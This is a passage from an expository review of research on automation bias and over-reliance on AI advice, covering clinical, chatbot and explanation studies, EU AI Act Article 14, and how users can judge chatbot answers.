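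In a 2012 review of studies of medical decision-support software, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that the rate of these in the review ranged from 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. The increase is relative, so if clinicians would get 20% of cases wrong unaided, wrong advice would raise this to about 25%.

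### Rejecting better advice

People also reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment or another person's. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst's group called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. People often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

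*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors change people's willingness to use a generative tool. Each of the 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The last column below shows what it would have been worth if the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they saw.

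| Failures seen | Average bid | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by much less than the chance of success did. Even for the most accurate version, they bid well below the expected winnings. These results show that people can underuse a good tool and also react too weakly to differences in quality. The low bids don't prove that participants distrusted the tool without good reason, because many people dislike gambling, and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could.

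### Pathologists and a program that counts tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 trained pathology experts who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimate. They did half the images under time pressure. The estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a real program, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

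The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one common sequencing method needs at least 25% tumour cells. They recorded automation bias when an expert's first estimate was correct, the program's was wrong, and the expert's second was wrong.

The experts were more accurate on average with the program than without it, but 7% of the aided estimates (about 39 of 560, from 28 experts judging 20 images each) met the definition of automation bias. The rate is higher if we count only the cases in which the program was wrong and the expert was initially right. If those made up a quarter of the total, for example, the experts gave in to the wrong advice in 28% of them. Some experts might have changed their answers even without the program, because estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and the study had no comparison group that judged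 the images twice without help.

To measure how far advice moves someone, researchers often use the weight of advice. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the weight is

$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving halfway is generally better if the adviser is equally good and independent. In a statistical model of the pathologists' judgments, the program's estimate had nearly as much influence as their own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

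Moving halfway toward a program's estimate can correct a mistake or cause one. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees 40% from the program and settles on 30%. If the true figure is 30%, the program's advice has corrected a mistake. If the true figure is 22%, the pathologist was correctly below the 25% line and has now crossed it. A negative consultation can therefore come from a sensible habit and is not always a sign that someone stopped thinking.

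Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Pathologists relied on the program less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Experience only partly protected radiologists in a 2023 mammography study, in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

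### Doctors with a language model

Both of those systems gave a number or a category. A language model also gives reasons, which doctors can assess but which might persuade them of something false. Two randomized trials suggest that doctors can underuse a model's good answers and rely too much on its bad ones.

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases to diagnose. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on average for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. So doctors could often have had useful help from the model that they either didn't get or didn't accept. But the researchers had written careful instructions for the model, while the doctors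 wrote their own, so part of the gap may come from the doctors' lack of practice.

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed training in the use of AI. One group could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT on six cases. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The second group scored about 73%, against 85% for the first. This difference combines the effect of seeing wrong advice with the effect of missing correct advice on the same cases. The trial still shows that training did not make the doctors reject the errors reliably enough to keep their scores up.

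### Right and wrong advice from the same chatbot

Neither trial directly compares how often people accept right and wrong advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) makes that comparison in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used seven questions of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

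In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

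The difference between the percentages of right and wrong advice that people follow shows how well they judge advice, which neither percentage shows alone. Someone who accepts all advice follows 100% of the right advice but also 100% of the wrong advice, so their difference is zero. The difference is also zero for someone who rejects all advice, because neither person's choices depend on whether the advice is right. A person who follows 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has a difference of 50 points and is much more discerning than either. The participants' difference was 12.9 points.

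That is close to the pessimistic case in the earlier discussion of Iizuka's formula for how listeners filter testimony. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and users accept its answers at these rates, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.927}{0.6\times 0.927+0.4\times 0.798}\approx 0.64$$

The users' own judgment would raise the accuracy of what they believe by only about four points.

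The difference varied across the three experiments. The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had answered correctly.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no limit or payment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
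| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The negative figure under time pressure deserves little weight, because the change from the untimed group was not statistically reliable. In the last row, payment and feedback made people reject wrong advice about twice as often without making them suspicious of right advice. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably. Motivated people who received it got 46% right, up from 31% without payment and feedback, but similarly motivated people got 64% right on a question they answered without the chatbot.

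"Following" here only means that a participant's answer matched the chatbot's. The wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants would have given them unaided. This inflates the 79.8% and makes the difference somewhat understate people's discernment. The accuracy figures from the first experiment avoid this problem. People without the chatbot got 46% right. Those with access to it, whether or not they used it, got 71% right on questions where it was set to be right and 32% where it was set to be wrong.

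Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not reliably fall as they faced more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of a machine's answer "cognitive surrender". Their experiments identified it from participants' answers, so someone who worked through the chatbot's justification and was convinced by it would count as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the justification.

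### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

The third experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback separately. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade the participant in the fifth.

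When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the consistently helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that information, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which the research team treats as equally persuasive. People therefore adjusted quickly to a bad adviser once they could see its record, but they learned almost nothing about its quality from five conversations alone.

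One reason is that participants had little knowledge of their own to compare with the chatbot's arguments. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of the questions right, no better than tossing a coin. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position, and usually no one tells them afterwards whether the answer was right. They may never learn that an explanation of why a bridge fell was wrong, whereas they would soon discover that directions were wrong.

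Participants also tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first and cut back only after evidence of errors, instead of building up trust as it proved helpful. In an experiment that compared advisers, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on other people 65% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, but in both findings people become more cautious when they see the machine fail.

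### Giving up "I don't know"

In all these experiments, people had to choose an answer. Outside the laboratory they can also suspend judgment, declining to answer because they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little had been written online about such minor details, and the researchers chose them because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

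In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model did so on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using wrong answers they had saved from the model. In the repeat, the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it. Blank answers and random typing counted as suspending judgment, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

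The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", on top of the small fixed fee that everyone received. These are the results of the experiment that reminded these participants of the payments before every question. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

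| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points replaced "I don't know", and the other 17 replaced right answers. So some people must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

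Across the three experiments, participants without payment got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% when they could consult it. Their confidence rose in the one experiment that measured it, from an average of 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it. Among participants with payment, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

The payments had a partial effect. They reduced how often people asked the AI for advice, from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions in the experiment shown above, and raised the share of right answers among people with access to it. They also raised the share of "I don't know" answers in that experiment, with and without AI, though an earlier experiment had found no reliable increase. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people suspended judgment, but none of the three experiments supported this.

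Even so, people with AI lost money on average by answering, when they could have lost nothing by saying "I don't know". Calculated from the last two rows of the table, the average loss per question was about 6 cents with AI and half a cent without it.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared beside each question whether or not people wanted it, as summaries now do in many search engines. It still changed whether they answered. Without payment, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%, and right answers fell from 27% to 7%.

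### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Following wrong advice can be rational if the source is usually accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their results because the advice in their experiments was nearly always wrong, so following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether someone acts reasonably depends on the information they have. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. They never saw the model's name and got no feedback, so they probably judged it by the chatbots they already knew. If those chatbots had usually been right, following the advice was reasonable.

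Given their beliefs, it was reasonable for participants with AI to answer instead of saying "I don't know". With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and they put theirs at about 74%. Their mistake was in that estimate, which would have been fair for many subjects, and they had little way of discovering that obscure film details were an exception.

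The figures from Shaw and Nave strengthen the objection. Suppose a chatbot is right on a share $a$ of the questions and people respond as they did in the first experiment. Access to it improves their accuracy if

$$0.71a+0.315(1-a)>0.458$$

which holds when $a$ is above about 36%. Even with very little discernment, then, people gained on average from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. That calculation applies only to puzzles on which people do badly alone, and an expert would need a much better adviser to benefit.

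Still, the rational account doesn't explain everything. A reward for accuracy made people consult the AI less, which should not have happened if they followed it only because they thought it the best way to get a right answer. This suggests that they had sometimes relied on it to save effort or because they didn't care about the result, which is understandable in a film quiz that paid the same small fee whether or not the answers were right. Shaw and Nave's puzzles also differ from the film questions in that participants could check the answers themselves. Adding up the prices would have shown them in a few seconds that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents, so following the wrong advice is harder to excuse.

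The film experiments are also weak evidence of how often current chatbots mislead people. The questions all concerned one kind of detail, and the researchers chose the model partly because it was easy to build into their survey. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question, about the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy. If a model gets most of the answers right, it could be an improvement for people to say "I don't know" less often. No one has yet tested whether people suspend judgment just as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

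People respond only weakly to the difference between right and wrong advice, and this seems likely to carry over to better models. A model that is right 95% of the time misleads people less often, but they also have fewer chances to see it fail and, on Parasuraman and Manzey's account, less reason to check it. They would then get good advice on most questions but be poorly prepared to notice when it is wrong.

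### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it.

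These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. A chatbot that someone asks about a bridge collapse is not a high-risk system, so Article 14 will not protect most readers of AI explanations.

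Where it does apply, awareness may not help much. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in using AI, and instructions did little in the older research on automation. The power to override a system also doesn't help a person who hasn't noticed that it is wrong. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article requires, with some exceptions, that at least two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That is a better safeguard than awareness, as long as the second person examines the evidence and doesn't just accept the system's answer too.

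## Whether explanations, sources and prompts to reflect reduce over-reliance

People have to notice that advice is bad before they can override it. Designers of AI systems have long hoped that explanations would help people notice, because a wrong answer ought to come with reasons that don't hold up. Their aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Making people more suspicious of all advice also reduces over-reliance, but they then reject more good advice as well.

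In early experiments, people given an AI's recommendation and its reasons did better than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI alone had done better still. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The people with help could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often, without learning anything from its explanations.

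Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually the text with the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

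On the beer reviews, workers scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also explained its choice. Explanations brought no significant gain over the confidence score on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so people were accepting more advice without judging it better. The exception was the book reviews, where people corrected slightly more of the AI's mistakes with explanations, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious.

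These results are now mainly of historical interest. The systems were small classifiers that didn't write their own reasons, and the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong answer to the logic questions. But current language models can also write fluent arguments for wrong answers.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Later experiments found that some explanations do reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reconcile these findings with earlier ones by treating reliance as a choice, often an unconscious one, about whether checking is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it.

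A simplified version of this idea fits in one line. Let $a$ be the probability that the AI is right, $V$ the value of a right answer to the user, and $c$ the effort of checking, measured on the same scale. If checking always reveals the truth, accepting the answer unchecked is worth $aV$ and checking it is worth $V-c$. Checking is the better choice when

$$c<(1-a)V$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 units and the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking its answer is then worth at most 2 units of effort. Someone who needs 5 units to solve the problem alone will accept the AI's answer, but will check it if an explanation cuts the effort to 1. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking is worth at most half a unit, so the same person will accept the answer without checking it, even with the explanation.

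Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In the largest, 50-by-50-square mazes, highlighting the path reduced over-reliance. It also raised overall accuracy, so people hadn't simply become more suspicious of the AI. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because following them on the maze took so much work. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version.

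The account had also predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes, but the researchers didn't find one. They suggest those mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but an account that doesn't specify in advance how hard a task must be is difficult to refute. The contrast between highlighted and written paths is better evidence for the account, since it held in both the medium and the large mazes.

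A more serious limit is that explanations in ordinary language often give readers nothing to check them against. Suppose a chatbot tells a pregnant woman that a drug is safe for her baby because it doesn't cross the placenta. She can see why the reason would support the conclusion, but she can't tell whether the drug crosses the placenta, because the explanation would read the same if it were false. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. Similarly, only a reader who already knows that a steady wind doesn't push at regular intervals can see the error in the resonance explanation of the bridge collapse.

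### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A link to a source might give such readers a way to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with the help of answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the sources were three links from the search engine Perplexity.

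The table shows the share of participants whose final answer agreed with Theta's. The last row is agreement with Theta's right answers minus agreement with its wrong ones, so a higher figure means participants were better at telling the two apart.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
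| Difference | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | 5.2 points | 3.0 points |

The figures are negative because of the questions chosen. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a preliminary test had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were often more plausible than the right ones.

Explanations raised users' agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report that difference as statistically reliable. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped users tell the two apart as well as reducing over-reliance.

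Explanations also made people less inclined to ask further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, but only 28% did so when the answer came with one. Some people may read an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer. In an earlier study, 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine interpreted its responses at least partly in this way.

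Sources alone gave the best results when the model's answers were wrong. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, adding explanations to the sources would improve their overall accuracy whenever the model was right on more than about 57% of the questions. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% right with both sources and explanations, and 69% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90% right, so rejecting correct answers can cause more errors than accepting wrong ones.

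Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got only 37% right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't use them. Some of this gap may arise because more careful people chose to click.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and usually led to accurate information even when Theta's answer was wrong. Chatbots in everyday use sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they provide weak support. A weak source that nobody opens may therefore have the same effect as an explanation, making right and wrong answers equally believable.

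Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can find a contradiction without knowing the subject, but participants still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it didn't.

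The researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation of a correct answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept correct answers.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

If people don't use explanations because they don't stop to think, a designer can interrupt them. A cognitive forcing function is a step, built into the moment of decision, that disrupts quick judgment and gets the person to reason. The idea came to AI research from medicine, where examples include checklists and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions:

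- the person answers first, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change the answer;
- the suggestion appears only after a 30-second wait;
- the suggestion stays hidden until the person clicks a button.

For each picture of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, some went through one of the forcing steps, and others had no AI. The table covers the choice of ingredient to remove. Its last row is a rough estimate worked backwards from the other rows.

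| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance on this choice. On the estimates in the last row, people also got better at telling right advice from wrong, as the gap between how often they followed each grew from about 8 points to 19. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on its right answers cancelled most of the gain on its wrong ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who never saw its answers did much better than people who saw them after a forcing step.

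For the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no good evidence here that answering first works better than waiting.

Participants also found the system more complex with the forcing steps, and those who liked and trusted it more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit most from the steps. On meals where the AI was wrong, their share of right answers for the full decision rose from 2% to 11%. Other participants' share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. On the simpler choice of ingredient, both groups improved by a similar amount.

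### Questions about an AI's plan

Waiting 30 seconds for a suggestion about a meal is quite different from reviewing a long document that an AI has written. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps in AI-assisted writing, with 214 participants and five tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants then went through one of four conditions before writing their feedback:

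- no extra step;
- a question about what the AI had assumed in one part of its plan;
- a question about what would happen if the most important part of the plan failed or changed;
- both questions.

The researchers judged whether each participant's feedback correctly identified an error or recognised that there was none. Participants asked to think about assumptions missed the fewest errors and wrongly rejected the fewest error-free drafts. This pattern is consistent with being better at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The question about assumptions was significantly better at preventing over-reliance than the question about failure, but not significantly better than no question at all. The paper's summary calls it the most effective at reducing over-reliance, which readers could easily take to mean that it was significantly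 better than no question.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and people, participants who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with participants who had no question. This analysis also ranked the conditions in the opposite order from the raw results, and people were more accurate on the tasks with errors, whereas in the raw results they were less accurate. Because of these reversals, I think the analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the question about assumptions would look better than no question. As published, the two analyses conflict, and the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than no question.

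Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions, although participants found both questions together more demanding than the one about assumptions. They also rated the combination as the most helpful, even though it did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so how helpful people find a prompt is a poor measure of whether it helps them catch mistakes. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each question on its own and no question, six preferred the one about assumptions, and one of them said it made the evaluation "more structured".

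The content of a question probably matters more than the interruption it causes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about a model's answer can help them recognize flawed claims. A reader of the bridge answer might learn more from being asked where the wind's rhythm comes from than from a 30-second delay.

### Expressed doubt, warnings and training

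According to *Is That Clear?*, first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can also reduce people's reliance on a model's answers. These expressions help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong. In the simulations by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's internal confidence did help readers make this distinction.

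A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is the same for every answer, so it can help only by prompting readers to check, not by showing them which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images. The trial tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the model's low-confidence words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it.

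Summaries of the evidence differ on how well disclaimers work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, while *PaperTrail* (2026), apparently summarising the same trial, says that simple, permanent disclaimers can be effective. The summaries agree more closely on two other remedies, highlighting uncertain words and withholding direct answers. *PaperTrail* reports that both reduced over-reliance, though they often took more time, but that neither reliably improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed less advice without getting much better at choosing which advice to follow.

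There is less direct evidence on training. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course in using AI, so their results can't show whether the course helped. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing steps at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about common errors of judgment. That research concerned doctors' own reasoning, but it is a reason to doubt that a lecture on automation bias would help chatbot users much.

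Practice with feedback seems more promising. In a study by Jones and colleagues, it taught participants to rely less on a bad adviser, but even with feedback, there was no sign that true advice was more persuasive in itself than false advice. Such practice can teach people how far to rely on a particular chatbot, but they may still be unable to tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

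## How a user can judge an answer

Few people get practice with feedback, or an interface designed to make them stop and think, so most have to judge a chatbot's answer with the habits they already use on books, websites and other people. Magnus examines five of these habits: relying on a source's authority, noticing whether it reads like an expert's writing, asking whether the claim is plausible, testing the source on familiar questions, and comparing several sources. He argues that most of them work poorly on chatbots. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which could not look anything up. Many systems in 2026 search the web and cite what they find, which weakens some of his objections but not all.

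### Authority and style

People believe an encyclopaedia or a professor of engineering partly because they have earned a reputation for being right. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have this kind of authority, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of what they write about. He imagines a language model trained on chess games, commentary and gossip. It might play well for a while and then make an illegal move, or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead. A chatbot's quotations can go wrong in the same way, because only numerical weights separate a source's words from everything else in the model, and the rest of the conversation can override them.

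If a system uses search to retrieve a page and links to it, the reader can open the page and consider who published it. The page's authority supports the answer only if the answer reports the page correctly.

Even a respectable publisher may pass on a model's mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a non-existent appeal decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and in October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case. Anyone who trusted the order because it came from a federal court would have been relying on unchecked AI text.

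Someone who can talk like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so style is a useful sign of what a person knows. Language models learn in training to write like experts whether or not the content is right, so a user can't judge their answers by style. This is still true when a model uses search, because the same model writes the prose around whatever it finds.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, without web access, 1,042 questions about Colombian law, of which 737 called for a written answer. Other language models then scored how directly each written answer addressed the question and how well it agreed with an expert's answer. Across 11,055 answers, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.08. Directness is only one part of style, but readers without legal training can notice it, and in this test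 it was almost unrelated to correctness.

Other features of chatbots may encourage trust even though they have no connection to accuracy. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues mention the use of "I" and the way ChatGPT's words appear one after another, as if somebody were typing them, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*.

### Plausible content and familiar questions

When a person makes a claim, a listener can reject it if it is wild, or accept it if it is plausible and sincerely made, at least when little depends on it. Magnus thinks that with chatbots, judging plausibility works only for rejecting claims. He asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it named the thesis's originators as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the thesis's name that this is wrong. Heersmink and colleagues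 report that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802, which anyone who knows roughly when Leonardo lived could reject.

Magnus rules out accepting plausible claims because a chatbot doesn't distinguish conjecture from assertion. That reason is now too strong, since current models often decline to answer when they are unsure, though some do this much better than others. But rejecting implausible claims has probably become less useful, because many errors are no longer absurd. Of the numbered legal provisions the models cited in the Colombian test, 1.6% did not exist, while 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, an error that a reader can't detect by asking whether the answer sounds right.

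Magnus calls testing a source on familiar questions "calibration", a term that usually means the match between confidence and accuracy. The test works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source were reliable only on what the reader already knew. Someone who finds a physics book right about mechanics can reasonably trust it about optics.

ChatGPT 3.5 had such a gap. It answered well about inductive risk, a much-discussed argument about how the consequences of mistakes should affect what scientists accept, but badly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears under that name in only a handful of papers. When Magnus asked about the thesis on its own, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. It produced several paragraphs about the thesis only after he had asked about inductive risk, so his earlier questions helped cause the bad answer.

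A system that can find one of those few papers should do better, but reliability can still drop where a user wouldn't expect. In the Colombian test, answers explaining the difference between two legal concepts averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while answers naming the judge who decided a case averaged 0.24. A lawyer who tried out a model on concepts would probably have expected names to be easier. Search should help most with bare facts like these, but the example shows that test questions need to be of the same kind as the real question. It is also better to ask the real question in a new conversation.

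Testing works better for choosing between models. The models that did best on the multiple-choice questions nearly always did best on the written answers too, even though their multiple-choice scores greatly overstated how reliable their written answers were.

### Comparing several sources

If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only

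$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001$$

or 0.1% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, all three are wrong in 10% of cases, and the second and third add nothing. Most real sources fall in between. Suppose a common mistake misleads all three on 5% of questions, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| Errors of the three sources | All three wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Half of them shared | 5% |
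| All of them shared | 10% |

So even partial sharing removes most of the benefit. This also happens with human sources, such as when three newspapers print the same agency story or textbook authors copy from one another.

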